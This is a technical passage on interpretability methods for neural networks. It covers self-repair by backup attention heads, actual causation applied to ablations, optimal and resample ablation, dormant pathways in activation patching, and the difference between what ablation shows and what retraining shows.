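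Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their measure excludes what the two prompts have in common. A backup head that responds to this shared signal could therefore have a slope near zero on their scale and still respond strongly to a deletion. L10H6 could be such a head. Its slope is −0.012, but its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers. Gradually scaling the name movers' whole output from its clean value down to zero would test this.

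### Measuring release and new support separately

Another way to test the claim is to measure how much the suppressors opposed the answer before an ablation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, did this on the name task in several larger models. They zero-ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and divided the repair into three parts: the reduced opposition of the copy-suppression heads, the change in direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and the effect of the final normalisation.

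After ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other components for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for the normalisation. On the clean run, the suppression heads lowered the right name's margin by 0.41, so even ending their suppression entirely would have supplied less than half of the repair.

The remaining 0.51 may not all be new support, because it is a net sum over every other component, and some of those may also have been opposing the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found individual MLP neurons that do this, and their effect would be included in the 0.51. Dividing it further would require checking the sign of each component's clean contribution.

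The balance also changes with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after removing heads that contributed 0.5 logits in total. In Pythia-410M, where the suppressors opposed the answer by about 1.1 logits on the clean run, reduced suppression offset about 73% of the loss. In Pythia-12B, where the suppressors opposed the answer by only 0.2 logits, reduced suppression offset little more than 10%. Other heads also compensated less in the larger models, so Pythia-12B's output still lost 0.38 of the 0.5 logits. In Pythia-410M, the margin ended up slightly higher than before the removal.

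Gupta and colleagues suggest that the smaller models need more suppression on ordinary inputs. In the four smaller Pythia models, the provisional prediction in the middle layers favours the right name by a wider margin than the final prediction does, and later layers reduce that margin. In the two largest, the margin is highest at the output. If this is right, the suppressors have a normal function unrelated to repair. The evidence so far is that suppression and the excess margin in the middle layers tend to develop together during training.

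Compensation also occurs when the primary heads are damaged rather than deleted. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues rounded the attention weights of ten retrieval heads to 4-bit precision, using a deliberately poor method. The heads stayed active but lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, while the output fell by only 0.54 logits. This is consistent with Ahmad and colleagues' claim that the response doesn't require a complete loss. However, a graded response can come from either reduced opposition or new support.

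Two of the Llama neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied show that a component can respond in a similar way from different starting points. On the clean run, L19.n2738 and L21.n4049 oppose the right verdict in the instruction-tuned model and have no clear role in the base model. In both models, they come to support the right verdict when the researchers push the verdict neurons far enough towards the wrong one, though more weakly in the base model. The weights determine how a component will respond to a change in the primary, and one can describe that response even if no ablation has taken place, but one has to measure the component's contribution on a particular input separately.

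## What an ablation result licenses about a real input

Saying that a component produced an answer makes a causal claim about a single event, the model's run on one prompt. Philosophers call this kind of causation actual causation. Two long-standing problem cases for theories of it have the same structure as networks R and C.

### Overdetermination and preemption

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies the concepts of overdetermination and preemption to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would shatter it. If the rocks arrive together, the shattering is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it shatters the bottle and preempts Billy's. In both cases either route to the outcome would have been enough, but in preemption only one of them operates, as *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*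 (2026) explains.

Network R is a case of overdetermination, since a and b are both active and either one alone keeps the output at 1. Andreas and Guenther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, represent overdetermination with a rule that e happens if c or a does, and R is a numerical version of that rule. Network C is a case of preemption, since a supplies the output and keeps b at zero while it does so.

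The simplest test for a cause is to ask whether the effect would have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1973 theory of causation on this kind of dependence. A single ablation applies the same test to a network. The test fails in both cases. The bottle would still break without Suzy's rock, whether Billy's arrives with it or after it, and removing a leaves the output at 1 in both R and C. Lewis accepted that something can be a cause without passing the test. He later revised his theory substantially in response to doubts about how it handled preemption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

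### Holding the backup at its actual value

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern gave a test that handles preemption better in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). An event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the event would have prevented the outcome, with some set of other variables held at the values they actually had. The set can be empty.
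3. No smaller part of the event meets the second condition.

To apply this to the two networks, let u = 1, let each component be either 0 or 1, and let the outcome be an output of at least 1.

In network C, a is 1 and b is 0 on the clean run. Setting a to 0 without holding b fixed makes b rise to 1, so the outcome still happens. But setting a to 0 while holding b at its clean-run value of 0 makes the output fall to 0. Component a therefore meets the second condition, and it meets the third because it is a single component. Component b isn't a cause, because the only way to change it is to raise it to 1, which doesn't prevent the outcome.

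In network R, a and b are both 1. Setting a to 0 leaves the output at 1, and holding b at its actual value doesn't change this, because that value is also 1. The same is true with a and b swapped. Setting both to 0 prevents the outcome, but setting only one to 0 does not, so the cause is a and b together, and each is only part of it.

The freezing test separates the two networks. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses the same definition to explain a network's predictions, and notes that the modified version allows variables to be held only at their actual values, while earlier versions also allowed other settings. Holding b at 0 in network R would make a look like a cause by itself, but b was never 0 on that run.

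In a larger network, it matters which components are frozen. If a component acts only through a later one, freezing the later one hides its effect, so freezing everything downstream can miss a cause. Halpern's definition requires only that the effect appear with some set of components frozen, so one successful freezing test is enough to establish a cause, but one failed test doesn't rule it out.

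The answer also depends on the outcome being explained. In GPT-2 small, the average logit difference was 2.29 after Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, and about 1.72 once they froze the backups too. If the outcome is a logit difference of at least 2, the name movers fail the simple test but pass once the backups are frozen. If the outcome is only that the right name beats the wrong one, they fail even with the backups frozen. With every later component frozen, the average would still be about 0.05, nearly a tie. These are averages, but the definition applies to one prompt at a time, so the name movers could be a cause of the right name winning on some sentences and not on others.

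Whether a suppressor counts as a cause also depends on which outcome we are explaining. In network S, component s isn't a cause of the output being positive, because a makes it positive despite s. But s is a cause of the output being below 1, since setting s to 0 would raise the output to 1.

### How far to trust the definition

Philosophers still disagree about the right definition of actual causation. Andreas and Guenther argue that even sophisticated tests based on counterfactual dependence fail on some cases from a group that includes overdetermination and preemption. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate a reasonable constraint on how to treat such cases. Halpern accepts that there may be no convincing way to prove a definition right, and that the best one can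 do is show it to be useful.

For networks like R, some of the disagreement is about how to use the word "cause". *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) counts each arsonist as a cause of the fire when they each drop a match and one match would have been enough. Under the modified definition, each arsonist is only part of a cause. Halpern acknowledges that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under this definition. Under either usage, an account of the clean run has to include both a and b in R but leave out b in C.

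### Mueller's advice for interpretability

Mueller argues that researchers who ablate one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. Some kinds of information may be more redundant than others, so these omissions could also bias conclusions about what models compute. Measuring effects on a continuous scale helps, but researchers usually then apply a threshold to decide which components belong in a circuit, which brings the problem back.

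He classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and writes that in such cases a simple ablation would reveal the primary component and miss only the backup. This is wrong for network C, where removing component a changes nothing. It can be right when the backup compensates only partly, because a sensitive enough measure will detect the remaining loss, such as the 11% drop after removing the name movers.

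As a remedy, Mueller recommends combining ablation with the reverse intervention, giving a component a high activation when it is normally inactive. Under this rule, a component is part of the causal graph if removing it damages the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. The rule finds both components in network R. It also finds b in network C, because setting b to 1 when u = 0 raises the output to 1. But b is zero on every ordinary input, so the rule puts it in the graph for a run in which it did nothing. The restoring test avoids this mistake by restoring b's clean value.

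Mueller borrows another example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. Living depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to live, since the hiker would have lived without it. An ablation in network C has the same structure. Removing a makes b respond, and the output then depends on b's response. This explains why the network still works after the ablation, but it doesn't explain the output on the clean run, where a is intact and b has no ablation to respond to.

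Mueller thought that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect would usually add up instead. The additive contributions in factual recall mostly support his view, but the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small suggest that the kind of redundancy in network R does exist, at least between individual connections.

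### Whether the ablated state resembles a real one

Halpern's test involves changing a component and seeing what follows, and this raises a practical problem. The rest of the network may never have received the new value during training. Li and Janson developed optimal ablation to reduce this problem. For a component A, they define the best constant over a task's inputs as follows:

best constant = the value c that minimises the average loss between (model with A set to c) and (unaltered model)

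One way to ablate a component is to replace its output with the constant that does the least damage on average, which is estimated by starting from the component's average output and adjusting it by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. Resample ablation, for example, inserts many different values, each of which would do some average amount of damage if used as a constant. The damage from resampling is the average of those amounts, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them.

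On the name task, optimal ablation agreed more closely with careful hand-made replacements than the other methods tested did. The hand-made method replaces a component's output with its output on a sentence that has the same wording but random names, which keeps most of the context consistent. When each method ranked the components of GPT-2 small, the rank correlation with the hand-made method was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for ordinary resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

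How good a circuit looks also depends on what replaces everything outside it. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task. With optimal ablation, the best circuit had 32% lower loss than the best one under the hand-made replacement, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand also compared much better with automatically found circuits under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, automatic searches found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Since Wang and colleagues had studied the task in detail, Li and Janson take this as a sign that the values inserted by the earlier methods had increased the hand-found circuit's loss. This is plausible, although optimal ablation's constants are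 trained on the task, so they can encode what is typical of it, such as that a name comes next.

Restoration experiments have a similar problem. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, researchers had hidden the subject of the sentence by adding random noise to its tokens, then restored one part of the network to the value it had without noise. Li and Janson replaced the subject with a trained constant instead. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. The effect that had looked spread over many layers with noise was concentrated in a few with the constant.

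A less harmful replacement can still trigger a backup. The search for the best constant favours values that trigger one, which is why it selects zero for *a* in network C.

### Dormant pathways

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for any part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention. Component b in network C is an example. Such pathways can be harmless, but they can also undermine a claim about how the network normally works. The fullest argument over them concerns a finer-grained intervention than removing a component.

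Researchers sometimes replace a component's activation along only one direction, because a model may store a feature as a combination of neurons. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing the output this way doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction.

They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

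h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2 × h2 + h3

Only h3 carries the signal. The output does not depend on h1, and h2 could affect the output but is always zero. On x = 1 the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and on x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Copying h3 from the x = 5 run into the x = 1 run gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

Suppose a researcher patches the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally. This sets h1 + h2 to 5, its value in the second run, and keeps h1 − h2 at 1. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works as well as copying h3, without changing h3. It uses the difference between the two inputs in h1, which has no effect on the output, to switch on h2, which is normally silent.

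Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small on the name task. They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP so that patching it would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped positions. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, which does carry the position signal.

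| What they replaced | Fall in the logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of 100% would erase the correct name's lead over the other name, and a negative number means the lead grew. Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but replacing the MLP's whole activation had a small, opposite effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch activates a path that the model doesn't normally use for this information. They accept that the MLP can also be described as containing two parts whose effects usually cancel, with the patch changing only one of them.

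### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as real facts about how the network represents information that a good method should discover. They also argue that the test Makelov and colleagues use would rule out a direction that everyone agrees is genuine.

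The test removes the part of a direction that the next weight matrix ignores, then patches along the remainder. For h3 in the small network, the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so h3 would count as an illusion.

This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line that the vector spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and the output then reaches 5. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote and expect it to make the discrepancy larger, but in this example rescaling removes the discrepancy. The example still doesn't demonstrate the test, because the illusory direction also gives 5. The toy network has only one output, so the part that remains points the same way whatever the starting direction,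 and the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a large percentage fall in the right name's lead can mean very little if the model was almost undecided to begin with. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so patching one matters if it consistently removes half the lead, even if it can't change the answer alone. On this task the model usually favours the right name clearly, so the 46.7% fall is probably a real effect. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably wouldn't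 work for any other pair.

For claims about a real input, the two positions are closer than they look. Wu and colleagues are right that a dormant pathway is part of the network's causal structure, just as b is part of network C, but Makelov and colleagues are right that the pathway's response to a patch doesn't show that it carried the signal on the clean run. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes that patching can overstate a component's role by using a direction that the unaltered model doesn't use, and that ablation can understate it because later components compensate.

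### Ablation and retraining

Ablation can also overstate how much a component contributes. In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) compared removing parts of a trained convolutional network with training the same network without them. The network labels each position in a sequence of 4,096, for example by deciding which of two populations each stretch of a chromosome came from. Each convolution covers a small window of positions, and stacking them widens the window from 9 positions to 2,049.

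In some versions of the network, the normalisation layers also provide context. They calculate an average over the whole sequence and use it at every position, so even a network with a narrow window receives some information about the rest of the sequence. If labels rarely change along the sequence, knowing which population is more common can be nearly enough to predict them.

On simulated chromosomes, removing the blocks that widen the window lowered accuracy by 0.351. A network trained without those blocks was only 0.042 less accurate than the full one, so the loss measured by ablation was 8.3 times as large. On real human sequences, it was 16.1 times as large. Tian attributes the difference to the normalisation layers inside each block, because removing the blocks also cuts part of the shared path that carries the summary.

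To test this, Tian changed only how the network calculates its normalisation and repeated the comparison at one level of difficulty:

| Normalisation | Loss by ablation | Loss by retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.374 | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | 0.437 | 0.374 | 1.2 |
| Across the sequence | 0.417 | 0.042 | 9.8 |
| Across the sequence and channels | 0.410 | 0.045 | 9.1 |

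The two methods nearly agree when the normalisation carries no summary and differ about tenfold when it does. This is good evidence that a network trained without the blocks gets its context from the normalisation, but weaker evidence about the original network. The loss by ablation is almost the same in every row, so the change in the ratio comes from the retrained networks. The original network may well have relied on the blocks, even though a network trained without them could manage. The labels are binary and guessing is right half the time, so losses above 0.4 also leave little room for the rows to differ.

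Tian accepts that ablation and retraining measure different things. Retraining shows what the task requires of this kind of network, though the retrained network may solve it in another way, while ablation shows what one set of trained weights does after a change. Neither directly measures what the component did on a particular sequence. A standard transformer normalises each position separately, so it lacks the shared path in this study, but the distinction also applies there.

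### Testing on natural variation

One way to avoid artificial states is to use the natural variation between real inputs, since a primary component acts more strongly on some prompts than on others. If a backup contributes more on the prompts where the primary is naturally weak, then it also compensates on real inputs, and the ablation has exaggerated an effect that occurs without it.

The three small networks show what to look for. Suppose that u is always 1, but that a sometimes falls short of it for reasons of its own:

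| Value of a | b in network R | b in network C | s in network S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.42 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.24 |

In R, the partner's contribution stays the same throughout. In C, it makes up for whatever is missing. In S, it also rises as *a* weakens but stays negative, so the suppressor is only opposing the answer less. As with an ablation, the sign of the contribution matters as well as the change.

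Natural compensation is hard to detect in a language model mainly because prompts differ in more than one way. A clear prompt may make both the primary and the backup act more strongly than an unclear one does, so the two would rise and fall together even if the backup also compensates. In GPT-2 small, the output norms of the name movers and their backups do tend to vary together, so a simple correlation could easily hide natural compensation.

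Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing prompts that have the same wording and an equally strong signal from the earlier heads. Matching prompts by their final logit difference would be a mistake, because when two contributions have to add up to the same total, one must be larger when the other is smaller, even if neither responds to the other.

L9H0 and L9H7 are useful controls because they are the two documented backups that come too early to respond to the name movers. If their contributions also rise on sentences where the name movers are weak, the sentences themselves must be responsible. Only a larger rise in the later backups' contributions would suggest compensation. To confirm it, one could raise the name movers' output to its usual level on such a sentence and see whether the later backups contribute less.

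The existing evidence is only suggestive. The backup name movers copy names on some ordinary text, so they also function outside ablation experiments. But their contribution of +0.57 on clean runs is an average over sentences, so it can't show whether they contribute more when the name movers contribute less.

A positive result would mean that compensation is part of how the model handles some real prompts, which would change how one describes the backups. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the name movers may never have been weak enough in the sample to trigger compensation, and the backups might still compensate on another kind of text.

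### Four claims and their evidence

Researchers often use "important" for four different claims about a component. The networks show that some of these claims can be true while others are false, even on a single input.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | a in C | b in C | Either one in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contributes on this input | Its effect on the clean run, with a freezing test where a backup may respond | Yes | No | Yes, jointly |
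| This input requires it | A worse output after removing it, with everything else free to respond | No | No | No |
| It could take over | A larger role once the primary is gone, and further damage from freezing or removing it then | No | Yes | No, it is already at work |
| The task requires it | Worse performance from networks trained without it | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The best starting point for showing that a component contributes on this input is a direct measurement on the clean run. That measurement can miss a component that acts through later ones. In Pythia-70M, for example, a previous search had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists but nothing that fed into it. When Mueller searched again with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, he found earlier features that detect numbers and rising sequences. A component can also contribute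 without being enough on its own. Wu and colleagues found that two heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 small mattered most for the position of the names, but transferring the signal through either one alone never changed the answer as intended.

An ordinary ablation is the right way to test whether the network needs a component on a given input. The result depends on the replacement value, so a large effect is more convincing if it persists across several reasonable replacements, including the least harmful constant. A small effect shows that the network can do without the component on that input, but the component may still have contributed to the output when it was intact.

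The claim that a component could take over is about the altered network, so testing it requires removing the primary component, checking that the suspected backup's support for the answer grows, and then freezing the backup to see whether the answer depended on that growth. In GPT-2 small, the backups pass this test as a group. They also contribute on the clean run, but much less.

Only retraining without a component can support the claim that the task requires it, and the retraining should be repeated with several random seeds because training doesn't always find the same solution. The large loss from removing the name movers and their backups together shows how much the trained GPT-2 small relies on them, but a model trained without those eleven heads might learn to use other heads to find the right name.
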